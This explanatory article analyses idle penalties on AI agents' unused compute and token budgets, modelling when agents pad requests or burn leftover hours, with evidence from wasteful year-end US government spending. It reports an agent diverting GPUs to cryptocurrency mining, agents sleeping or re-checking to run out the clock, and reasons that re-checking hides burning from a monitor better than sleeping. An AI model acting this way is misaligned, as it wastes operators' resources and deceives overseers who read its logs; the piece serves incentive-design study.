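# Penalties for unused resources and the incentive to burn a granted budget

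## What is a penalty for unused resources, and what is it meant to prevent?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a code runner. Each step uses computing time, money, or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and by which providers bill). Operators therefore give an agent a grant, an amount it may use for the task. Some let the agent ask for more, which means it can ask for too much. One proposed safeguard is an idle penalty, which counts against the agent for each granted unit it leaves unused. Its supporters hope that the agent will then request only what it expects to need. But the agent might instead keep requesting too much and use it all up to avoid the penalty.

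Suppose an agent is granted the 100 GPU-hours it requested and finishes the job after using 60. A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs AI models. Whoever made the grant can deal with the remaining 40 hours in at least four ways.

The simplest way to handle unused resources is to take them back for free. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalog of 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, describes a small-scale version in which a program reserves the estimated cost of each model call against a shared budget and refunds the unused part when the call returns. The AI company Runway does something similar with its own chips. In an example from its *No Idle GPUs*, a team that has reserved 80 GPUs but is using only 64 lets others borrow the remaining 16 and can reclaim them later. When returns are free, our agent ends up in the same position whether it asked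 for 60 hours or 100, so it has no reason to waste the extra 40 or to trim its request.

The hours can also expire on a fixed date. For an agent that has one task and then stops, this works as well as letting it return unused hours without penalty. An agent with other work will want to use the hours on whatever work is available before they expire, much as a government department spends its remaining budget in the last weeks of the financial year.

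A third grantor takes back the 40 unused hours, concludes that 60 was enough, and makes the next grant 60. Taking back the hours (a clawback) doesn't hurt the agent, but the smaller grant does. If the next job needs 90 hours, the agent starts it 30 short because it was frugal on this one. This creates an incentive to spend everything, which economists call the ratchet effect.

The fourth way is the idle penalty. Suppose the agent loses one point for each unused hour, so its 40 unused hours today lower its score by 40 points. Of the four, only this one puts pressure on an agent to use up its hours when it has no later task and no other purpose for them.

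### Hard caps and request channels

A hard cap is a limit that something outside the agent enforces, so the agent cannot exceed it. In *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for agents that do AI research, a service checks the remaining balance before each paid operation, and even training runs already under way stop when the money runs out. Other budgets are softer. The feature described in Anthropic's *Task budgets* shows the company's model, Claude, a running countdown of tokens, but the documentation calls it "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and Claude may overshoot if it is in the middle of something. The documentation also warns that if the budget is far too small, Claude may decline the task, shrink it, or stop early with a partial result.

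That is the argument for a request channel, an approved way for an agent to ask for a larger grant. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes that an agent close to its limit should simplify its approach or "negotiate for additional resources", since killing it may throw away plans and knowledge it has built up. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, a worked example for Anthropic's developers, describes something close to this in a working product. An agent was writing a market brief under a cap of ten cents. The session paused at twelve cents (the platform checks between model requests, so the last one ran over) with its files and conversation intact. Avilla raised the cap to five dollars, and the agent finished the brief having spent 1.83 dollars in total, with no penalty for the 3.17 dollars left unspent. The agent never asked for the increase. In unattended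 use, a notice goes to a supervisor program, which decides whether to raise the cap.

### Why asking for too much does harm

When a job reserves resources it doesn't use, other users go without them. CNCF's *The problem nobody talks about* (2026) explains that on Kubernetes, a widely used system for assigning jobs to machines, a job that requests four GPUs holds all four even if it keeps them busy only 20% of the time. The University of Virginia, which has seen significant queuing delays for its GPUs, tells researchers: "Right-size, don't over-ask." A sample warning email in Princeton University's *time limits gpu* lists five jobs that were each allocated two days on four GPUs but ended after roughly an hour and a half, about 3% of the allotted time. People submitted those jobs, so requesting more than is needed is hardly peculiar to AI.

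An agent's unused tokens usually don't keep anyone else waiting, so this harm is smaller for tokens. But a second harm can come from slack, which is capacity that someone approved for a task but that the task turns out not to need. An agent may use it for a purpose nobody approved. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on the training of an agent model called ROME, describes an agent that diverted GPU capacity to cryptocurrency mining although no prompt had asked for it.

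### The case for charging, and the way round it

The best argument for an idle penalty is that, without one, agents have a reason to request more than they need. If an agent asks for 60 hours and needs 70, it fails the task or has to ask again. If it asks for 100 and needs 60, it can return the other 40 without penalty. Sensible agents therefore pad their requests, and the approver learns very little from them. The requests are also hard to check, because the agent often knows more about the job than the approver does.

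A penalty for unused resources gives an agent a reason not to pad its request when it decides how many hours to ask for. The approver doesn't have to judge how hard the task is, only measure hours granted minus hours used. The penalty is also meant to make spare hours available earlier than a clawback can. A clawback frees the 40 hours when the job ends, but on a system that reserves whole chips, other people have already waited for them by then. A smaller request would have left those hours free from the start.

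An agent can reach a leftover of zero by asking for 60 hours and using 60, or by asking for 100 and using 100, so the leftover alone doesn't show which it did. The penalty can influence the request only until the agent has made it. After that, the agent can change only how much it uses. An agent that asked for 100 hours in good faith and finished by hour 60 now faces a penalty of 40, which it can avoid by running the chips for nothing. Consuming part of a grant only so that it is not left unused is called burning. Burning also has drawbacks for the agent, including the risk that someone notices, and the next section examines whether the penalty outweighs them.

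Users quickly think of running pointless work to avoid looking idle. The University of Florida cancels jobs whose GPUs sit idle, and the questions and answers in its *Idle GPU Policy and Guidance* include one about running something just to keep the chip busy. The answer is "Nice try, but no!", though the entry shows only that the staff expected someone to try it. Amazon provides better evidence that people actually do this. After the company began tracking employees' token consumption on internal leaderboards, some automated unnecessary tasks to raise their totals, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Neither rule is quite an idle penalty, since Florida ends the job and Amazon says the numbers play no part in performance reviews. But in both places low use looked bad, and running unnecessary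 work was an easy way to hide it.

### Honest mistakes and useful extra work

A request is honest if it matches the agent's own estimate of its need, and an over-request if it exceeds that estimate. The amount left over doesn't determine which it was. If an agent expects to need 100 hours, asks for 100 and uses 60, it has made an honest forecasting error, but an idle penalty still applies to the 40 unused hours. If another agent expects to need 60 hours, asks for 100 and then loses the extra 40 to a bug, it has over-requested, but it avoids the penalty because no hours remain.

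Forecasting errors are common, and they can be underestimates rather than the overestimates that the penalty is meant to correct. *BAGEN* (2026), a study of how well agents predict their own costs, finds systematic optimism and estimates that shift between the first turn and later ones. An optimistic agent presumably asks for too little, so pushing its requests down further would be a mistake.

The word "estimate" is also ambiguous. If an agent thinks a task will most likely take 60 hours but could quite possibly take 100, the right request depends on whether the grantor wants a best guess or an amount that will almost certainly be enough. The request channel should make clear which is wanted. Operators often want the second. Anthropic advises developers to start from the 99th percentile of their past token use, the amount that was enough for 99 tasks in 100. A budget of that size is meant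 to leave some tokens unused on nearly every task, so an idle penalty would punish the agent for slack the operator intended.

Burning also has to be distinguished from useful extra work. If the agent spends its spare 40 hours checking the answer a second time, that may be the best use of them. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends telling Claude to verify its work before it finishes, because this reliably catches errors, especially in coding and mathematics. The guide makes an exception for Claude Opus 5, which already checks its own work well, so the instruction can lead to excessive checking that adds tokens and delay. Whether an extra check is valuable or wasteful can therefore depend on the model, and the usage log looks much the same either way.

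Whether the second check counts as burning the budget depends on why the agent ran it. It is burning if the agent would have skipped the check, given the chance to return the hours without penalty. Otherwise it is work, though perhaps not very useful work. An idle penalty makes this harder to judge because it gives the agent a motive to find a second check worthwhile.

### Where a penalty can sit

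Designers can put the penalty in the training reward, the score that shapes a model's habits during training. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) also puts budget incentives in the reward, but to encourage success within a stated budget rather than to penalise unused resources. The trained agents kept to their budgets better than the base models did, and the gains carried over to budget sizes they had not met in training. This suggests that a badly chosen budget term could also affect behaviour in cases its designers did not have in mind.

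Instructions can also encourage a model to use its budget, through wording alone. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) introduces a Budget Tracker, which adds each tool's used and remaining budget to every round of the agent's work, along with the fairly neutral line "Make the best use of the available resources." A sample prompt for very long tasks in Anthropic's guide is more explicit: "It's encouraged to spend your entire output context working on the task". This is meant to stop the model from giving up early, and there is no penalty for using less, but a model that took the sentence literally might treat unused context as a fault.

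Finally, the penalty can be part of the rule that sets later grants, which is the ratchet from the third version of the case. It works only if someone is still there to be hurt by the smaller grant. That may be an agent that persists from task to task, or the person who runs the agent, who then has a reason to tell it to use the whole grant.

### What Agent Contracts does with a leftover

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, offer one of the more complete formal specifications of an agent's budget. Their motivating case is an overrun: two agents fell into a loop of mutual clarification that lasted eleven days and produced a bill of 47,000 dollars. A contract in their framework is a tuple of seven parts,

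$$C = (I, O, S, R, T, \Phi, \Psi)$$

where *I* and *O* specify the inputs and outputs, *S* the tools and skills that the agent may use, *R* the resources, *T* the time limits, Φ the criteria for success and Ψ the conditions that end the contract. *R* can cover several resources at once, for instance 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and 5 dollars. Each resource *i* has a budget $b_i$, and consumption up to time *t* must satisfy $c_i(t) \leq b_i$ for every *i*. A monitor outside the agent checks after each action and halts it on a breach. This is a hard cap with a gap in it, because the cost of a model call becomes known only when the call ends. In one of the trials an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had consumed 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it.

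Unused budget goes back to a shared pool at no charge. When agent *j* completes its work, the difference between its budget $b_j$ and its consumption $c_j$ becomes available to others:

$$B_{\text{available}} = B_{\text{reserve}} + \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{completed}} (b_j - c_j)$$

The reserve is a buffer, typically 10–15% of the total. Our agent's 40 unused hours would go into the sum and help whichever agent ran short. Its contract would count as fulfilled, as if it had used all 100. Where agents request their own budgets, Ye and Tan have a coordinator allocate "with caps to prevent over-claiming". These caps limit what agents can request but don't penalize leftover hours.

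Ye and Tan also give a reason to doubt that penalties suit language-model agents at all. A sanction works only if its target is still there to feel it, and these agents typically exist for one task and then disappear. Ye and Tan therefore halt an agent that breaks its limits and hold the orchestrator, the agent or program that divided up the budget, responsible for the allocation. This is a strong objection to a penalty on later grants but a weaker one to a penalty in the training reward, because the model brings its trained habits to every new task.

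One of their experiments gives an idea of how much of a budget agents can leave unused without having asked for too much. Agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems, once under a contract with 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. Mean use was 3,461 tokens under the contract and 34,606 without it. The success rates were 52.9% and 60.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The saving can't be attributed to the token budget alone, since the limit on rounds changed too. But the average run under contract used only about 7% of its budget, leaving more than 46,000 tokens unused. An idle penalty would have penalized the agents for those tokens even though the experimenters had set the budget, and the penalty would have been largest for the runs that used the fewest tokens.

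## When does the penalty produce honest requests, and when does it produce waste?

An idle penalty makes an agent ask for less only while the agent loses less by returning an unused hour than by burning it. Beyond that point, a heavier penalty no longer changes the request, and the agent burns the hours it would otherwise have returned. A small model, devised for this reference, shows why. Its main formula is standard in inventory theory, and economists have long studied people who can falsify what others measure.

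### The model

Before it starts work, the agent requests *r* GPU-hours, and the approver grants them in full. The agent doesn't yet know its need, *d*. It knows only *F*(*r*), the probability that *d* is at most *r*. Then it begins the job and learns *d*.

Three numbers describe what is at stake for the agent, all in points of the score it is trying to raise:

- *v* is the value of each hour that the task needs and the agent has.
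- λ is the idle penalty for each granted hour left unused.
- δ is the burn cost of each hour, which includes the trouble of running pointless work and the risk that someone notices.

It is easiest to start at the end. Suppose the job needed fewer hours than the agent requested. The agent can return each excess hour at a cost of λ or burn it at a cost of δ, and it will choose whichever is cheaper. An excess hour therefore costs it min(λ, δ), and its payoff is

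$$v\,\min(r,d)\;-\;\min(\lambda,\delta)\,\max(r-d,\,0)$$

Now go back to the request, and consider whether to add one more hour to it. With probability 1 − *F*(*r*) the agent will need that hour and gain *v*. With probability *F*(*r*) the hour will be excess and cost min(λ, δ). The agent should keep adding hours until the expected gain equals the expected cost:

$$v\,\bigl(1-F(r)\bigr)=\min(\lambda,\delta)\,F(r)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad F(r)=\frac{v}{v+\min(\lambda,\delta)}$$

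The penalty affects the request only through min(λ, δ). While λ is below δ, raising λ lowers the request. Once λ passes δ, the minimum stays at δ, so the request stops falling, and the agent burns every leftover hour.

### Worked numbers

Suppose the need is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 hours, and *v* is 1. The agent then requests 100/(1 + min(λ, δ)) hours. The table gives the request and the average number of hours the agent returns, burns or lacks.

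| Idle penalty λ | Burn cost δ | Request | Returned | Burned | Unmet need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | above 0.25 | 80 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 80 | 0 | 32 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 or more | 50 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |

With a penalty of 0.25 and a higher burn cost, the agent requests 80 hours and returns 32 on average. If the operator raises the penalty to 1 and the burn cost is only 0.25, the agent still requests 80 hours but burns the 32 it would have returned. Its average payoff is 40 points in both cases. Under the heavier penalty, the agent returns no hours and never incurs the penalty, so an operator who judged the policy by returned hours would think it had worked perfectly.

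When the agent loses nothing by burning hours, the penalty only causes waste. The agent requests 100 hours, as it would without the penalty, but burns the 50 it would have returned.

A penalty of 1 works as intended only if burning an unused hour is at least as bad for the agent as returning it and taking the penalty. (If the two are equally bad, assume that the agent returns the hour.) The request then drops to 50 hours and the agent burns nothing, but the job falls short by an average of 12.5 hours.

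### A charge on requests plus a subsidy on use

Let *x* be the number of hours the agent uses, whether on the task or on nothing. The agent loses λ for each of the *r* − *x* hours left over, and

$$-\lambda(r-x)=-\lambda r+\lambda x$$

An idle penalty is therefore equivalent to a charge of λ on every hour requested plus a subsidy of λ on every hour used. The charge restrains requests, and the subsidy refunds it on hours the task needed, so an agent that requests 60 hours and needs all 60 incurs no net charge. But the usage meter counts burned hours the same as needed ones, so the agent gets the same refund for both and burns hours whenever the refund exceeds the burn cost.

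If the operator kept the charge but dropped the subsidy, the agent would request hours until *F*(*r*) = (*v* − λ)/*v*. With λ at 0.25 it would request 75 hours, and it would have no reason to burn any of them, because burning an hour would no longer earn it anything. But it would also be charged for the hours it needed, and with λ at 1 it would request none. A later section considers request charges with refunds given only for useful work.

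### Why even a restrained request is not a forecast

The agent faces the newsvendor problem from inventory theory. A newsvendor must decide how many papers to buy before knowing how many customers will come, and unsold papers are worthless by evening. *Beyond Expected Profit* (2026) gives the vendor's profit in terms of a cost *b* for each unit of unmet demand and a cost *h* for each excess unit. The agent's payoff is the same expression, with *v* in place of *b* and min(λ, δ) in place of *h*. The standard solution is to order enough to cover demand with probability *b*/(*b* + *h*), known as the critical ratio. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) suggests using similar reasoning to decide how many servers to allocate to a computing job.

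The agent's request is a quantile, an amount that the need will stay within with a given probability. In the example, an agent that requests 80 hours expects to need 50 and thinks there are four chances in five that 80 will be enough. Its request is therefore honest if the approver wanted an amount that would be enough four times in five, but too high if the approver wanted a best guess.

Changing the penalty changes which quantile the agent reports. When the penalty for an excess hour equals the value of a needed hour, the agent reports the median, which here equals the average. But if most jobs are short and a few are very long, the median can be far below the average.

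The approver also can't recover the agent's forecast from the request without knowing *v* and δ. If two agents have the same forecast and each loses 0.25 points per excess hour, but a needed hour is worth 1 point to the first and 3 points to the second, they will request 80 and 92 hours. The approver might think the second agent has the harder job, when the requests differ only because a needed hour is worth more to it.

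The agent's attitude to risk also affects its request. *Beyond Expected Profit* studies decision makers who look at the average result in the worst cases instead of the average over all cases. If our agent considered only its worst half of outcomes, it would request 40 hours, because its lowest payoffs come from jobs that need few hours. If it instead measured how far each outcome fell short of what a perfect request would have earned, it would still request 80. The two ways of scoring lead to the same request for an agent that maximises its average payoff, but they can lead to different requests for a cautious one.

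### How heavy should the penalty be?

Suppose that other users lose 0.25 points for each idle hour because they have to wait, and that the agent values needed hours as the operator does. With no penalty, the agent requests 100 hours and leaves 50 idle on average, so the other users lose 12.5 points. A penalty of 0.25 reduces the total loss to 10 points, 8 from idle hours and 2 from unmet need. With a penalty of 1, the job runs short so often that the total loss is about 15.6 points, more than with no penalty, even if the agent never burns any hours.

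The best penalty equals the harm that an idle hour does to others, as long as the agent's burn cost is at least that high. If the burn cost is lower, the penalty should equal the burn cost instead. For example, when both are 0.1, the agent requests about 91 hours and the total loss is 10.7, which still achieves most of the possible improvement. The best penalty for tokens is close to zero, because unused tokens usually keep nobody waiting.

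### When burning more is harder to hide

A constant burn cost is too simple, because 40 pointless hours are much harder to hide in a log than one. Suppose instead that the burn cost is almost zero for the first hour and rises by a fortieth of a point with each further hour. The agent then burns hours until the burn cost of the next one would exceed the penalty for leaving it unused, and returns the rest.

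With a penalty of 0.25, this agent requests 81 hours. On average it burns about 8 and returns about 25. With a penalty of 1, it requests 60, burns 16 and returns 2. The heavier penalty lowers this agent's request, contrary to the simpler model, but it also doubles the burning and raises unmet need from about 2 hours to 8.

Whether this is a good trade depends on what happens to returned hours. If other users can use them immediately, the lighter penalty looks better because it wastes less. If the hours come back too late for anyone to use, returning an hour is nearly as wasteful as burning it, and the heavier penalty cuts the total excess from 33 hours to 18.

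*Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) studies a similar problem, in which two parties want to share a risk. One has an uncertain endowment whose outcome everyone can see, but the owner can falsify that outcome at a cost. For a broad class of such costs, the best contract that prevents falsification is flat over low outcomes and rises by less than one unit per extra unit of outcome over high ones. The gentle slope limits what the owner can gain from each unit of falsification. The comparable limit for an idle penalty is λ ≤ δ.

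Lacker and Weinberg also find that the best contract overall may involve some falsification. In the model with a constant burn cost, going above δ only adds waste, but if the burn cost rises, an operator may accept some burning in exchange for smaller requests.

### Approvers who trim requests

So far the approver has granted whatever the agent requests, but many approvers would suspect padding and cut the request. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) analyses an informed sender who wants a receiver to overestimate some quantity. Almost every sender exaggerates, even though lying harms the sender and larger lies do more harm. The receiver expects this and discounts the claims, so nobody is systematically fooled, but a truthful sender's claim would be discounted too.

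An agent whose approver routinely cuts requests by a fifth has to ask for 100 hours to get 80. This padding undoes part of the restraint the penalty was supposed to produce, unless the approver agrees to stop trimming.

In Kartik's model, the top of the scale also limits exaggeration, and senders with different needs make the same highest claims there. If a request channel has a maximum, the neediest agents may likewise all ask for it, so the approver can't tell which of them needs the most. Kartik finds that claims come close to the truth only when lying greatly reduces the sender's payoff.

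### Can agents forecast their own needs?

The formula assumes that the agent knows how likely it is to need each amount. Current evidence gives reason to doubt this, as agents overestimate their need for some resources and underestimate it for others.

Agents tend to underestimate how many tokens a task will take. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), eight coding models inspected 500 software tasks and estimated their token use. Every model usually guessed too low, and the correlation between estimated and actual use never exceeded 0.39. For two models, making the estimate cost more than twice as much as doing the task.

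To give a quantile, an agent has to estimate how widely its use could vary, as well as make a single best guess. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked agents for a range that should contain their token use nine times in ten. The ranges that agents gave before starting contained it only 52.7% of the time. A separate predictor trained on records of past runs reached 82.0% with ranges about twice as wide, although its single best guesses before the start were on average no better than those of the strongest rival method. An operator with good records may therefore know the spread better than the agent does, which weakens the reason for asking the agent.

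By contrast, models tend to overestimate clock time. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that models from four families expected tasks to take four to seven times longer than they did, often predicting minutes for work that took seconds. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested three recent models on 222 tasks and found that between 63% and 83% of each model's forecasts were too high. One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, overestimated about threefold.

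In the example, an honest agent can request too little or too much if it misjudges its need. Suppose the agent loses 0.25 points for each excess hour, and its true need lies between 0 and 100 hours. If it believes the range is 0 to 50, it will request 40 hours and fall 18 short on average. If it overestimates the range threefold, it will request 240 hours and have 190 left over on average, and it will burn all the leftover hours if the penalty is above the burn cost.

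The model also assumes that the agent learns its true need once work begins, but this can fail too. *BAGEN* replayed agents' runs and asked the agents at each step whether they could still finish. In runs that eventually failed, the agents still rated success feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Such an agent may keep spending because it believes the task requires it. That spending is wasteful, but it isn't burning, because the agent would have spent the same without a penalty.

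### Do agents respond to the score?

The penalty works as the formula predicts only if the agent cares about the points and works out what they imply for its request. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, tested something close to this. They gave three older models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B) a newsvendor problem with demand between 1 and 300 units and told them to maximise their total profit over 15 rounds. Each unit sold for 12 francs. The best order was 225 units when a unit cost 3 francs and 75 when it cost 9.

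GPT-4 ordered 182 units on average in the first version and 175 in the second, a cut of 7 units when it should have cut 150. GPT-4o also cut its order by about 7, while LLaMA-8B ordered slightly more when it should have ordered far less. People in an earlier experiment did somewhat better, cutting their orders from 177 to 134. All of them stayed too close to the average demand of about 150. Liu and colleagues report that the models' biases persisted even when the prompt included the formula for the best order.

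Newer models may well do better. But if an agent's requests respond this weakly to costs, an idle penalty will do little to restrain them. It may still cause burning, because the agent only has to notice that it has hours left and that leftover hours lose points. That is much simpler than choosing a request, which requires weighing uncertain needs against several costs. A penalty in the training reward could therefore teach a model to burn hours before it teaches the model to ask for fewer, though this is a guess based on the structure of the problem, not on experiments.

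The model also gives every needed hour the same value, but many jobs are worth little until they are finished. In one of Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's computer-use tasks, an agent that stopped early scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. Suppose our job is worth 50 points if the agent finishes it and nothing otherwise. If the penalty is 0.25 per excess hour, the agent will request the full 100 hours instead of 80, because falling one hour short would lose all 50 points.

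### More than one task

The newsvendor model relies on unsold newspapers being worthless the next day. *Multi-period Newsvendor Model* (2026) notes that unsold stock in most other businesses keeps some value. An agent's unused hours also keep some value if rollover lets the agent save them.

Rollover reduces the agent's net loss from an idle hour. If the penalty is 0.25 per idle hour and a saved hour is worth 0.25 on the next task, the two cancel out. The agent then has no reason to burn hours, but it also has no reason to limit its request, so it will ask for 100 hours. It may need to ask for less next time.

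The ratchet effect, in which unused budget leads to smaller future grants, can produce waste even without an official penalty. Suppose each unused hour reduces the agent's future grants by an amount worth 0.5 points. If the agent loses only 0.25 points by burning an hour, it burns the hour to avoid the larger loss. The next section covers expiring budgets, which Liebman and Mahoney model for government departments.

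### How cheap is burning?

Everything above depends on δ, which an operator can rarely observe directly. Kartik lists three sources of lying costs that also apply to burning: the risk of getting caught and punished, the effort of producing the falsehood, and a dislike of lying. For an AI agent, these would be the chance that a monitor notices, the work of running something useless, and any reluctance to waste resources that it learned in training.

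An agent can use up a granted budget with almost no effort. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on tasks "for a full" stated period, so using the time was part of the instruction, and there was no penalty for stopping early. They then read the transcripts of 49 runs in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished tool-based tasks on time. In 11 runs the agent was still making progress near the end, in 24 it was re-checking earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to have finished and then slept until the time was up. In another test, a model from Anthropic had its answer to a science question after about 20 seconds of a 75-second period and kept checking the clock until the time had passed.

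A sleep command uses up clock time with almost no tokens or effort. Anyone who reads the log can see it, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko don't treat it as evidence that the agent tried to evade monitoring. Re-checking is harder to judge because it may be useful. An agent that wanted to burn time without getting caught would therefore do better to re-check than to sleep, and a monitor that looks only for sleeping would mostly lead the agent to burn time in other ways.

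Operators can try to deter burning by punishing it. Suppose that burning takes no effort and a monitor catches one burned hour in 20. With an idle penalty of 1, the punishment must be at least 20 points per caught hour to deter burning. But the monitor will make mistakes. If it also wrongly flags one needed hour in 100, the agent loses an average of 0.2 points for each needed hour it uses, so each is worth only 0.8 to it. The agent then requests 44 hours instead of 50, and unmet need rises from 12.5 hours to about 15.

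## What do expiring government budgets show?

Most discretionary money that the US Congress gives a government agency expires on September 30, the end of the fiscal year. By then the agency must commit the money to contracts or return it to the Treasury. The Treasury charges no penalty for returned money, but agencies still rush to spend it before the deadline. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney 2013, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2017) provides the most thorough evidence on this rush.

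### Saving early and spending everything late

Liebman and Mahoney start with a model of one agency and one year, which they divide into two halves. Congress sets a budget *B*. At the start of each half the agency learns how useful spending will be in that half, a number they call α. An influenza outbreak or a change of military strategy would raise it. Spending *x* dollars is then worth α*v*(*x*), and each extra dollar adds less than the one before, because the agency funds its best projects first and its contracting staff can handle only so much. In the first half, when α₁ is known and α₂ is not, the agency solves

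$$\max_{x_1,\,x_2\,\ge\,0}\;\alpha_1 v(x_1)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\alpha_2 v(x_2)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_1+x_2\le B$$

In an invented example where *v* is a logarithm, the agency has 100 million dollars, and the need in each half is equally likely to be low or high. Each additional dollar of spending is worth its cost up to 25 million dollars in a low-need half and up to 75 million in a high-need half.

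The agency spends about 33 million dollars in the first half if need is low and 60 million if need is high. The average is about 47 million, which is less than half the budget. The agency tends to hold money back because need may be high in the second half, when it can't get more. If need is low in both halves, the agency enters the second half with 67 million dollars, of which only 25 million will buy anything worth the price. It spends the rest anyway, since even a poor purchase is worth more to it than money that expires.

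The agency wastes money even in the first half of the year. It spends 33 million dollars when only 25 million is worth spending, because a dollar it saves may go to a poor purchase in September.

In this model, the agency and Congress put the same value on each project, and they differ only in that Congress also considers what the money could do elsewhere. Neither is lazy or dishonest. Liebman and Mahoney call spending wasteful when its last dollar brings less value than it would elsewhere, so wasteful spending can still buy something useful.

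### The last week of September

To test the model, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) examined nearly all US federal purchases from fiscal 2004 to 2009, a total of 14.6 million contracts worth about $2.6 trillion. Agencies committed 16.5% of the spending in the last month of the fiscal year and 8.7% in the last week alone, which was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year.

Purchases surged at every major agency in the last week of the year. That week's share of annual purchases ranged from 3.6% at the Department of Transportation to 20.4% at the State Department. The share varied much more by type of purchase. Agencies signed 28.6% of the year's building contracts in that week and made 18.4% of their furniture purchases, but only 0.7% of their fuel purchases.

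The law explains much of this variation. Agencies may use a year's money only for the genuine needs of that year, so an official can't order the next twelve months' gasoline three days before the money expires. But almost any building could use some repairs. The rule prevents obvious stockpiling, so agencies spend the money on things they can always argue they need. Similarly, an AI agent using up its budget can justify re-checking its work more easily than running a sleep command.

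A former procurement officer on the West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney that he got a call every September 30 at nine in the evening, when the fiscal year had just ended on the East Coast. The caller asked whether the officer could use some money in the three hours he had left. Consistent with his account, contracts below 100,000 dollars, which need less oversight, were 75% higher in the Pacific time zone on the last day of the year, while larger contracts showed no such rise.

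Congress often passes budgets months late, which leaves agencies less time to plan and contributes to the rise in spending at the end of the year. But Liebman and Mahoney estimate that a delay of ten weeks, about the average in those years, adds only one percentage point to the last week's share of the year's spending.

### Were the late purchases worse?

A surge in spending does no harm if agencies have planned good uses for the money. To measure quality, Liebman and Mahoney used a public dashboard that rates the government's major information technology projects. Their sample covers 686 projects with total planned costs of 130 billion dollars. Each project has a score from 0 to 10, which is the average of a cost rating, a schedule rating and an assessment by the agency's chief information officer. If the officer's assessment is lower than this average, the assessment is used as the score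 instead.

Projects that began in the last week of the year had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower score, depending on which other differences between projects Liebman and Mahoney took into account. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they can rise much faster than the chance itself. If the chance is 50%, multiplying the odds by five raises it only to 83%. In an early abstract, Liebman and Mahoney (2013) called the late projects 2.2 to 5.6 times "more likely" to score below the central value, which is a stronger claim.

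These estimates weight each project by its cost. About 49% of last-week spending went to projects in the bottom two of five score bands, compared with 9% in the rest of the year. When every project counts equally, the shares are 11% and 6%. A few very large, low-scoring projects therefore account for much of the result, though last-week projects do worse either way.

The whole difference comes from the officers' assessments, as year-end projects didn't have significantly worse ratings for cost or schedule. Liebman and Mahoney have a good reason to trust the officers more, since an agency that misses a cost or schedule target can improve its rating by resetting the target. Still, the main evidence of waste is officials' opinions of projects in their own agencies.

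Those officials might mark a project down because they remember that it began in the September rush. To check this, Liebman and Mahoney compared scores from officials who had been at their agency for more than three years with scores from newer ones. For late projects, the odds of a higher score were 0.07 times the usual odds under long-serving officials and 0.28 times under newer ones. Liebman and Mahoney consider these results similar and think such bias unlikely. The estimates are too rough to show that the two groups differ, but the odds fell more under long-serving officials, who are more likely to remember the rush, so the check is only mildly reassuring.

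Another possible explanation is that the least capable contracting staff leave things until September, and their contracts would be bad in any month. But when Liebman and Mahoney compared projects from the same office, the late ones still scored about 0.8 points lower. They could do this for only 275 projects, and when they weighted these by cost, the estimate was too imprecise to show whether there was any difference.

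Agencies may also work through a fixed list of projects from best to worst. Later projects would then be worse, but the deadline wouldn't waste any money because the agency would buy everything on the list anyway. Liebman and Mahoney reply that, under this explanation, letting agencies keep money for next year shouldn't change when they spend it. Letting the Justice Department do so apparently did change when it spent the money.

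Liebman and Mahoney are more cautious about why late projects turn out badly. The share of purchases that were opened to competition but drew only one bid was 1.7 percentage points higher in the last week, from a base of 20%, which suggests that staff were in a hurry. Agencies may also have saved their least important projects for the end. Liebman and Mahoney can't tell from the data how much each explanation contributed.

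### What happened when a department could keep the money

Since 1992 a special law has let the Department of Justice move unspent money, up to 4% of its annual revenue, into a fund for IT and related projects. It can use the fund for up to five years. Because this rollover applies to only one kind of purchase in one department, it allows a useful comparison. The table shows the share of the year's purchases that fell in the last week.

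| | IT purchases | Other purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 3.4% | 9.3% |
| Other agencies | 12.1% | 8.5% |

At other agencies, the last-week share was about 3.5 percentage points higher for IT than for everything else, while at Justice it was about 6 points lower. Liebman and Mahoney take the difference between these gaps, 9.5 points, as the effect of rollover. Their method controls for anything unusual about Justice as a whole or IT as a whole, but not for anything unusual about IT at Justice other than the fund. Still, the effect is large, and it is what the model predicts.

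There is almost no evidence on quality, because only 15 of the rated projects belonged to Justice and only one of those began in the last week. That project had the highest score of the 15. Liebman and Mahoney report that the difference is statistically significant, but they urge caution because the result depends on a single project.

Rollover also lets departments keep money they don't need, which is the problem an idle penalty is meant to prevent. In 2008 Senator Tom Coburn complained that the Justice Department ended every year with billions of dollars unspent and kept them instead of returning them to taxpayers. Although rollover gives a department less reason to waste leftover money, it also gives the department less reason to admit that its budget was too big.

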